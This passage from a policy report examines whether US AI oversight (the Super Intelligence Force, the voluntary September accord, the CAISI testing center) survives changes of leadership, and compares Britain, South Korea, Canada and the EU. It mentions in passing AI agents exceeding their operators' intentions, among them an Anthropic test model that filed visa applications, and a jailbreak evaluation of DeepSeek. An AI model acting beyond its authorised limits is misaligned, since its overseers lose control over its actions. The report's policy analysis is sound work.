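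By early September the government had written a framework for reviewing the models but had not published it. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, objecting that the government was getting priority access to advanced models through a confidential process (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards). It is unclear which officials wrote the framework or whether the clearinghouse opened.

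The government has a fair reason to keep some of this secret. Details of what an unreleased model can break into would help attackers, and companies won't hand over models if their rivals can read the results. But officials could publish the rules of the review, such as which models qualify, who examines them and for how long, without giving away anything dangerous.

Secrecy also makes the policy easier to drop, because people outside the government can't object to departures from a document they haven't read. A new secretary could shorten or end the review, and outsiders might first learn of it when a company mentions that officials no longer ask for its models.

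### The September accord

Trump wrote on the weekend of September 19 that he would create an AI Force, modeled on the Space Force from his first term, and appoint a new czar. The announcement surprised his advisers, according to Curi. Trump invited people with a "High I.Q." to apply. He wanted to "cherish" the technology, answer the "doomers" who called for a slowdown, and leave harms to the existing criminal justice system.

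Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026) reported that three-quarters of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on September 22 worried that AI companies were doing far too little to prevent serious harm to society.

On September 29, Trump brought the heads of the big AI companies to the White House to sign what he called an accord on super intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Six firms signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting.

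The signatories promised four layers of oversight for their most advanced models: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by their boards. Companies normally oversee their accounts this way. Managers set up checks, the company's own auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a committee of the board reads the results. The approach is sensible, but it works for accounts partly because securities law requires it and punishes executives who sign false statements. The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

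Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an outside audit is more than self-policing if the auditor is competent and can publish its findings. The accord's weakness is that the company picks the auditor and can stop paying it.

A voluntary promise made to one president's staff seems to have little standing with the next, even when both want roughly the same thing. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, promised Biden's White House that they would test models internally and externally before release. They intended the promises to last until Congress or regulators put similar rules into force, which hasn't happened. The 2023 commitments therefore never formally ended, but Trump started again with a new document and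 a different set of companies.

The September accord could still be strengthened. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine. Clayton may also let the companies create a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Clayton knows that model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The authority pays its staff from members' fees, so it doesn't need a new appropriation each year or a new head after each election. A similar body for AI might outlast several coordinators. But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the authority, and the SEC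 must approve its rules. Without equivalent powers, an AI body would have to set standards that even its least willing member would accept.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump appointed Clayton on October 4 after two weeks of jockeying for the job. Curi's list of possible czars included Kupor, Krishnan, Cairncross, Michael and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, and her sources expected financial conflicts to push Trump toward people already in government. Anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to give up shares just as both companies prepared to go public. Trump avoided that problem by choosing Clayton, who had already been confirmed in July as director of national intelligence.

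Trump also avoided the limit on working days, because Clayton is a full-time official. But Clayton is busier than Sacks was, because he coordinates AI in addition to overseeing the country's intelligence agencies.

Trump announced the Force in a social media post. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are also members. Riley (2026) reports in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Sacks were to advise from outside government, but Ruberry (2026) counts Sacks as a member in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

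The group's charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". These two instructions can easily conflict, and the second is almost word for word Sacks's position. Clayton also rejected the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in September, telling CNBC, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." Clayton, the second czar, thus continued Sacks's approach to regulation.

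The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted the charter, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That puts the deadline at February 12, 2027, or February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement.

By then the Force should have set out AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. It asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biological and other dual-use applications, and risks from failures of "model control and accountability". Sacks, the former czar, will therefore have a say in the advice his successor receives, which favors continuity over a fresh look.

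According to the White House, the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Riley reports that they are to recommend how agencies could respond better to security breaches under their existing powers. Agencies can carry out this plan quickly because it needs no new powers, but agency heads can also abandon it quickly by using their powers differently.

Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord. Michael was to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems early. The Force immediately had a case involving an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

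It's hard to tell what they would do about it. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a supplier, but neither power requires companies to report incidents. Biden at least cited a statute when he required companies to report large training runs. The current system may still work while companies want the administration's goodwill.

### A new chief of staff

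The Force originally reported to Trump and Wiles. On November 6, the White House (2026) announced that Miller would take over Wiles's job, and Miller did so less than four weeks after the Force first met.

Miller told West Wing staff in his first week that he meant to overhaul key procedures and personnel, according to Political Wire's *Inside Stephen Miller’s First Week as Trump’s Chief of Staff* (2026), relaying a CNN report. He has also been much more visible than Wiles, giving speeches and defending Trump on television (Trapnell, *Stephen Miller is already a different chief of staff to Susie Wiles*, 2026). A chief of staff who is the administration's leading advocate has less time to get departments to agree, although Miller's closeness to Trump could make him effective when he does step in.

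Miller's arrival also led to the Force losing Cairncross, one of the two leaders of its accord group, by November 20. The intelligence director and the cyber director had led the group together, and Clayton now held both posts.

In December the White House was moving to fill what The Information called a "void" in AI and cyber policy. The steps already visible, Clayton's acting role and Davies's nomination, concerned cyber policy. Neither replaces Wiles, since Davies would advise on cybersecurity and Clayton can chair a meeting of cabinet members but can't overrule them. An argument between Bessent and Hegseth over AI would still go to Miller or Trump.

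Events have so far changed the direction of policy more than the departures have. Trump returned to office promising to clear away Biden's safety rules, and within 18 months he was asking companies to let officials examine their models before release. The June order came soon after Sacks left, but Sacks still had influence with Trump. The pressure for the order came from Bessent, who was alarmed by what the new models could do to computer networks, a problem that a full-time czar with Sacks's views would also have faced.

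### The testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI for the federal government. Biden's Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress had not written it into law when Trump returned to office, so the Commerce secretary could have closed it.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. In August 2024 she signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. That November and December, the institute and its British counterpart published results from early tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Kelly left in February 2025, a couple of weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

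In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of regulation under the guise of national security. Most of its work stayed the same. CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, and in July the AI Action Plan gave it a leading role in testing advanced models for national security risks.

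The renaming may have saved the center. An office called the AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for a Trump appointee to abolish, and one that promoted "innovation" and examined Chinese models was much easier to defend. But the change also narrowed the center's public role. CAISI's best-known evaluation of 2025, published that September, was of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using a common jailbreaking technique, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI's findings about unreleased American models became public mostly through the companies that made them.

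The agreements with developers continued after Kelly left and the institute was renamed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with CAISI, including flaws that government testers had found and the companies had fixed. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which made the testing program larger, at least on paper, than it was when Biden left office.

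CAISI has had at least four heads since January 2025. Collin Burns, an AI researcher known for work at OpenAI on whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, was director for only days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, stayed three months. Arvind Raman, the engineer whom Trump had nominated to lead NIST, then became acting head. A company deciding whether to let officials test an unreleased model with some of its safeguards switched off has to trust the people who will do it. Each new director has to earn that trust again, although the technical staff the company deals with may not have changed.

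In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff now answer to the White House and that the center has stopped publishing.

Closer ties to the White House could get the testers' findings to Clayton and Miller faster, and a warning from the testers might stop a release where a report from NIST would have been ignored. But the arrangement removes the distance that helped NIST's Cybersecurity Framework outlast the White House coordinator in 2018. If the testers answer to the White House, each vacancy there will affect them directly.

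Ending publication does more damage to continuity. A published test can't be revoked, and the next administration, a state regulator or a researcher can build on it. Unpublished results stay with whoever controls the files. Some of what CAISI finds about hacking should remain secret, but its predecessor published scores and methods in 2024 without explaining how to carry out attacks.

The five developers' agreements are voluntary, and either side can end them. It is unclear how many models the companies are still sending to CAISI. The June order gave the design of pre-release review to the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, but not to CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department. Developers may therefore be unsure which part of the government wants to see their models first.

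### The record on the four measures

| Measure | White House coordination | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| The post exists | In changing forms: an adviser, then the chief of staff, then the chair of a task force | Yes, under a new name and an acting head |
| The rule is in force | The June order and the September accord stand; companies' part in both is voluntary | Agreements with five developers, all voluntary |
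| Staff and money remain | Borrowed from other agencies; several key people have left | Staff remain but reportedly answer to the White House |
| The practice continues | Review framework written but unpublished in September; fate of the clearinghouse unclear | Testing hard to verify; publication reportedly stopped |

CAISI's first three results would look respectable in a survey of federal agencies. The center survived a change of president, a change of name and several changes of director, and it signed up more companies. Only the fourth result shows much of a problem, and the evidence for it comes largely from one news report, because the testers no longer publish the material that would usually show they were at work.

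The White House column is harder to judge fairly because the Force was less than two months old at the start of December. Its February report will be a better test than its membership list. If agencies have received definite instructions with names and dates by then, some of the work could continue after Clayton leaves, as some of Sacks's work did through the AI Action Plan.

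## AI policy after changes of government in other countries

Two successive prime ministers have kept Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which an earlier one founded, even though it has no statutory basis. The European Union's AI Act is one of the strongest AI laws anywhere, but lawmakers postponed many of its duties six days before they were due to begin. Both cases seem to contradict the American record, in which all four AI provisions that Congress had required outlasted the 2025 handover.

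| Policy | Legal basis | Change of leader | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Sunak to Starmer, 2024; Starmer to Burnham, 2026 | Over 100 technical experts, now at the center of government |
| UK frontier AI bill | Never introduced | The same | Still a promise |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Act of December 2024 | Yoon to Lee, 2025 | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |
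| Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill of June 2022 | Trudeau to Carney, 2025 | Died in January 2025 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | The same | Outlived the bill, with C$50 million over five years |
| EU AI Act | Regulation of 2024 | New Parliament and Commission, 2024 | In force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The British institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, how fast their technology was advancing. Sunak started a taskforce with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. He put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he had created earlier that year. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, it tests new models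 that companies share voluntarily.

Labour won the UK election of July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. The change was limited, though. In a letter to Parliament that year, Kyle still listed both the models themselves and people misusing them as possible sources of danger.

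Turnover among ministers and advisers was rapid. Britain had three technology secretaries between the institute's founding and July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders about AI-assisted hacking in April, and by late July Liz Kendall's department was being broken up. Starmer's first AI adviser, the investor Matt Clifford, lasted about six months. His successor, Jade Leung, was also AISI's chief technology officer, and she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Three weeks later Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

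Many of the people who left one job soon took a related one. Leung became the institute's vice-chair. Henry de Zoete, formerly Sunak's AI adviser, now directs AISI with Nate Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Oliver Ilott, AISI's first director, now runs Burnham's new AI Taskforce as a senior civil servant, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, was Starmer's science minister. Brookings' method of counting White House turnover would record most of these moves as departures, although hardly any expertise left the government.

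Burnham also split up the technology department on July 22 and moved AI strategy and AISI into the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the breakup a mistake, because such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and this one came just as the department had recovered from being set up. That complaint seems fair for the department, but AISI was less affected. In late November its website still described it as part of the abolished department.

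### Why it lasted without a statute

Agreement between the parties explains much of the continuity. Labour had no reason to close the institute, since Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to go further than the Conservatives. In November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

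A new leader from the same party as a program's founder may still end it, though. In his first week, Burnham scrapped the digital identity scheme that Starmer had been rolling out (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Burnham had publicly opposed the compulsory version of the scheme. He had no such objection to AISI, and its work is useful to him. He wants an agreement on AI safety at the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027, and AISI is drafting technical standards for it.

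The institute was useful because of its staff. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. A prime minister who closed it would have lost that access and could not have rebuilt the team quickly.

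Cavanaugh and Singer also credit the institute with creating a national industry in which more than 12,500 people check AI systems for customers. If they are right, that industry would be a constituency for the institute, much like the one that protects American drug grants. But the figure comes from a 2024 government estimate, when the institute was about a year old, so the institute can't have created most of the firms in the industry.

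Funding has also continued. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without specifying the institute's share. In Britain a government with a majority can expect Parliament to approve its budget, so AISI depends on the Treasury and the prime minister and does not face the yearly risk that a hostile committee will cut its funding.

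### Seventeen days without new models

The most serious interruption to the institute's work came from Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Restoring access took 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). At the time, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was withholding its latest model. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models again, after work with the developers and the US government.

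AISI had its budget, staff and directors in place during those 17 days, but it had no legal power to demand the models. A British statute could have required the companies to provide them, although nearly all of the companies are American and probably would not have defied their own government to comply. They might at least have had to explain their refusal to a British regulator.

### The bill that Labour promised

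Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie cited this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which urged Burnham to keep it. The new government mentioned such legislation in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for Parliament, but did not list a bill. That November, Kyle said he would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The bill was then delayed, reportedly because ministers wanted to avoid a clash with the Trump administration and feared driving investment away.

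Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats, so it could have passed the bill without opposition votes. This makes the British case unusually clear, because when an American AI bill fails, it is hard to know whether the president lacked the votes or did not want it to pass.

Events have since made the promise harder to ignore. In September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one at AISI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee found that Britain had no legal framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a release.

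Narayan says the government will legislate "wherever necessary". So far it has said only that it will consider adding reporting rules for serious AI incidents to its cybersecurity bill, which is already before Parliament. That could get a reporting duty into law quickly. But the bill deals with essential services such as hospitals and power companies, so it is not well suited to rules about how AI companies train and release their models.

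### South Korea's act

South Korea passed its AI law during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on December 14. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. The law merged 19 earlier bills, and most of the text was ready before the crisis.

South Korea's acting president could have vetoed the AI act. Han Duck-soo, who first stood in for Yoon, had vetoed six opposition bills a week before the vote. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, let the act become law in January 2025, which suggests Yoon's side had no serious objection to it. Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025. His party had held a majority in the Assembly when it passed the act, so he inherited a law his side had voted for.

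The act took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and must assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending. Developers must manage safety risks throughout the life of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden used for his reporting requirement. The act also gave a legal basis to the country's AI safety institute, which had opened inside a state research center a month before the vote.

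Lee wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, and companies pressed him to delay the regulatory duties. A lawmaker in his party proposed putting them off for three years. The science ministry instead kept the original date and said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Even after that, the maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, would do little to deter a large company. The duties have survived the change of president, but it is too early to tell whether they will be enforced.

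### Canada's bill and its institute

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Critics objected that the act left most of the important definitions to later regulations and gave enforcement to an official inside the industry department. Justin Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, and the bill was still in a House of Commons committee two and a half years later.

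On January 6, 2025, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session and killed the government bills that had not passed, including its AI bill. The Commons could have revived the bill in the next session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before it had the chance. After the Liberals won, Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said that he would not bring the old bill back in full and wanted lighter rules.

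The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, less than two months before the prorogation, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It did not need its own legislation, so it was unaffected when the bill died. Nobody had to defend it either, because it was small, mostly funded research, and did not require companies to change anything.

Dino (2026) reported in *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation* that Canada's prime minister set up an advisory council in October 2026. Its members include Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who studies AI governance. An advisory council can't replace a law, and more than four years after Trudeau's government introduced its bill, the duties it would have put on AI companies have not taken effect.

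### The European Union's postponement

The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. Elections in June moved the Parliament to the right, and the Act came into force in August. Thierry Breton, the commissioner most closely associated with the law, resigned in September. Ursula von der Leyen began a second term as head of the European Commission, the EU's executive, with more emphasis on competitiveness.

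The first parts of the EU AI Act still took effect on time. Bans on uses such as social scoring began in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August. The developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and several countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review. It moved the start date to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

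There was a good practical reason to wait, since companies can't easily comply with standards that don't exist. The delay is still an example of the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Companies that prepared in 2025 spent money early, while those that gambled on a delay saved it, and both will remember this as the new dates approach. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. Systems released during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to follow the rules.

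Even so, changing the statute took a public proposal, a vote in the Parliament and the agreement of most member governments, and the process lasted eight months. Lawmakers also replaced the Commission's proposed start date, which would have depended on the standards, with fixed dates. The Commission could withdraw its separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI without these steps because it had not become law, and it announced in February 2025 that it would do so.

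### What a parliamentary system changes

None of these cases involved a leader who came to office promising to repeal the existing AI policy, as Trump did. Labour had promised to go beyond Sunak's policy, Lee's party had voted for the Korean act, the Liberals kept power in Canada, and von der Leyen remained president of the European Commission. The cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when leaders neglect or reconsider AI policy, but weak evidence of what happens when they are hostile to it.

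Successor governments that broadly agreed with their predecessors could easily keep existing testing institutes. The policies that failed or were delayed were mostly ones that would have cost companies money: the British and Canadian bills, the European high-risk duties and the Korean fines. Politicians who agreed on the goal did not necessarily agree on who should pay for it. European lawmakers voted overwhelmingly for the high-risk duties, then postponed them two years later.

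Technical staff probably affected what the institutes could do more than whether they survived. The British institute has far more expertise than the Canadian one, and both still exist. Closing the British institute would be a greater loss because of that expertise, but no prime minister has yet wanted to close it.

How well a statute protects AI policy depends on the system of government. A British prime minister with a solid majority can usually repeal a law within a year, which most American presidents can't do, so putting AISI into statute would protect it much less than it would protect CAISI. Britain lacks a legal duty on companies to hand over models, and the institute can't create one itself, however long it lasts. A statute in the EU offers protection closer to the American kind, because a law needs approval from both the Parliament and the member governments. South Korea's president,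 Lee, could not have cancelled the AI Basic Act with a signature, as Trump cancelled Biden's order.

Parliamentary systems also replace fewer people when the government changes. A new British government brings in new ministers and political advisers, but the officials below them are permanent. While CAISI's directors kept leaving, AISI's senior staff mostly moved between related jobs. The prime minister, Burnham, can still interfere, and could do so more easily now that AISI sits in his office, but so far he has made its warnings more public. On November 30 he had the institute publish a letter telling him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. By then, CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing.

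## Which institutional designs have kept commitments in force

Statutes have been good at keeping White House offices open, but the American commitments that outlasted a change of leader have mostly belonged to departments and agencies. Offices usually combine several designs, which makes it hard to tell which one kept them open. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, for example, has a statute, a Senate-confirmed head, a say over other agencies' budgets and its own grants. The most useful evidence comes from comparing offices that differ in only one or two respects.

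### A post that only the president creates

A president can fill a post like this in a day, as Biden did with Zients, but a bill to create it would hardly have reached a committee in that time.

The post can end just as quickly. Presidents created coordinator posts for cybersecurity, Ebola and COVID-19, and none of them still exists. The Super Intelligence Force has the same legal basis, and nobody outside the White House can make its members follow their charter.

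A short-lived post can still start lasting work, as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator did with NIST's framework. An adviser who spends a year drafting instructions for a permanent agency may achieve more than one who spends four years chairing meetings.

### A statutory White House office with a confirmed head

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) are useful to compare because Congress created them within two years of each other and the president can dismiss either director at will. ONCD stayed open through three vacancies, while OPPR lost its whole staff within six months of a change of president.

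The Senate confirms the cyber director but not the pandemic director, and the Vacancies Act covers only confirmed posts. When a confirmed post falls vacant, the first assistant normally becomes acting head automatically, unless the president picks someone else. At OPPR, the pandemic director's office, no one takes over until the president chooses a leader.

Confirmation is probably only part of the explanation. ONCD had about four times as many positions as the pandemic office, and hackers attack the government all the time, whereas years can pass between pandemics. Confirmation can also slow appointments, as it has at PEPFAR.

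Nixon abolished the White House science office in 1973, and Congress created the present one by statute in 1976. Every president since has kept it, but Trump went almost two years without a confirmed director in his first term. A statute of this kind reliably preserves an office for later presidents but does much less to make the current president use it.

The Office of National Drug Control Policy skipped its legally required strategy in 2017 and 2018 with little consequence. To prevent the same with AI strategies, Congress could withhold part of the responsible White House office's budget until it delivers one, as defense bills often do with required reports. The risk is that a president who wants the office to fail would welcome the cut.

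### Power over money

Coordinators' power over budgets has ranged from giving an opinion (the cyber director) to certifying budgets (the drug czar) to dividing the money (the global AIDS coordinator). Even the power to divide the money, the strongest of the three, did not protect PEPFAR in 2025, when the administration stopped the spending at a level above the coordinator.

Frazier wants Congress to give ONCD more authority over cyber investments. He cites a Solarium Commission warning that the office's lack of such authority leaves federal resources "missing, fragmented or duplicative". The argument is reasonable for cybersecurity, where agencies spend billions of dollars defending their own networks.

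Budget certification transfers poorly to AI safety because companies bear most of the cost of testing and reporting. A coordinator who could certify every agency's AI budget might protect CAISI's staff but would have no power over a company that declined to hand over a model.

Grants might do more for continuity. If Congress funded AI testing laboratories at universities in 20 states, 40 senators would have a reason to object to a president's attempt to close the program, much as police chiefs have objected to moving the HIDTA grants. The program would probably be less capable than a single good laboratory, because it would spread scarce experts too thinly.

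### "Primary responsibility" in law

The Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements for the president, is the best American example of a White House coordinator that grew into a lasting institution. Until the 1950s the State Department led trade negotiations. Congress thought too many trade decisions were being made for diplomatic reasons, so in 1962 it created a Special Representative for Trade Negotiations, whose office became part of the Executive Office of the President.

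Nixon's aides considered folding the U.S. trade representative's office into a new White House council on international economic policy. Congress responded in the Trade Act of 1974 by making the office statutory, giving its head Cabinet rank and making the representative answerable to Congress as well as the president. The council expired in 1977. In 1979 Jimmy Carter issued a reorganization plan, which Congress allowed to take effect, giving the renamed trade representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carry it out. The law also makes the representative the president's "principal advisor" on trade and the country's chief negotiator.

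The office has since survived two presidents who wanted to merge it. Reagan proposed a combined trade department in 1983, and Obama asked for power to consolidate the trade agencies in 2012. Congress agreed to neither.

The policies of the Office of the US Trade Representative have a mixed record of surviving changes of president. Its staff spent years negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, and Trump withdrew from it three days after taking office in 2017. But Biden kept the tariffs that the office imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 under its own legal powers, and raised some of them in 2024. Both parties had turned against trade with China by then, so their agreement may explain the tariffs' survival better than the office's powers do.

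Frazier proposed in June 2026 that Congress use the trade law's wording for the Office of the National Cyber Director. The director would have "primary responsibility" within the Executive Office of the President for developing, coordinating and assessing the national cyber strategy, and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. Congress could also authorize the office to stop agencies from issuing regulations that conflict with each other or with the national strategy. Frazier thinks this would reduce disputes between agencies over authority, though he says it would not guarantee better policy.

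The wording would have given Cairncross a better claim to run the government's response to AI hacking in the spring of 2026, but it would not have stopped Trump from listening to Sacks and calling off the order. Trump has followed the trade representative's own mandate only loosely. When he announced Howard Lutnick as Commerce secretary in November 2024, he also gave him "direct responsibility" for the trade representative's office. In 2025, Bessent led the trade talks with China.

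Words alone may not have made the trade office strong. Foreign governments need one person to negotiate with, and Congress must approve many of the agreements, so both have a practical reason to deal with the representative. A cyber or AI coordinator has no equivalent task that only that office can perform. Reviewing new AI models before release might become one if Congress assigned it to the coordinator.

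### A technical body inside a department

Technical bodies rely on career officials who know the subject, hold the records and stay when the appointees above them leave. Such officials have kept the work of NIST and Britain's AISI going under leaders of different parties.

CAISI has the same kind of staff but less protection. In June 2026, two members of the House released for discussion the Great American AI Act, a broad package that includes an old draft bill to establish CAISI in law. The Commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Establishing the center in law would stop a secretary from abolishing it, but the secretary could still replace its director every three months. Requiring CAISI to publish its test results would be more useful, since it has reportedly stopped doing so.

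Career staff also have less job security than they did. The Trump administration has pursued rules that make it easier to dismiss career officials whose jobs influence policy, and that group could plausibly include scientists who advise on whether a model is safe.

Understaffing can also make a technical body ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block its release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A hostile administration could therefore end the testing by not replacing staff, without repealing anything.

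Drug regulation has the opposite default. A new drug has to wait for approval, so companies lose money when the Food and Drug Administration is short of reviewers. In 1992, with the industry's support, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and it has renewed the fees every five years since. No president has let the reviewing lapse, though critics reasonably worry that an agency so dependent on the industry's money will be too friendly to it.

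A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would apply a similar default to AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an Energy Department program that would require developers to submit models above a set amount of computing power for testing before putting them on the market. Contractors, including universities, employ the scientists at nearly all of the department's national laboratories, so the testers would be one step further from a new president's appointees.

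### A commission that the president could not dismiss

For most of the twentieth century, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the White House was to give power to several commissioners with fixed, staggered terms, limit how many could come from one party, and let the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Agencies with some insulation of this sort lasted longer in Lewis's data.

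In 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any such cause. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that Congress cannot give removal protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). Executive power includes filing lawsuits for the government and much of what a regulator of AI companies would need to do.

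Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The dissenters worried about the other commissions, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed many whose protections are now in doubt.

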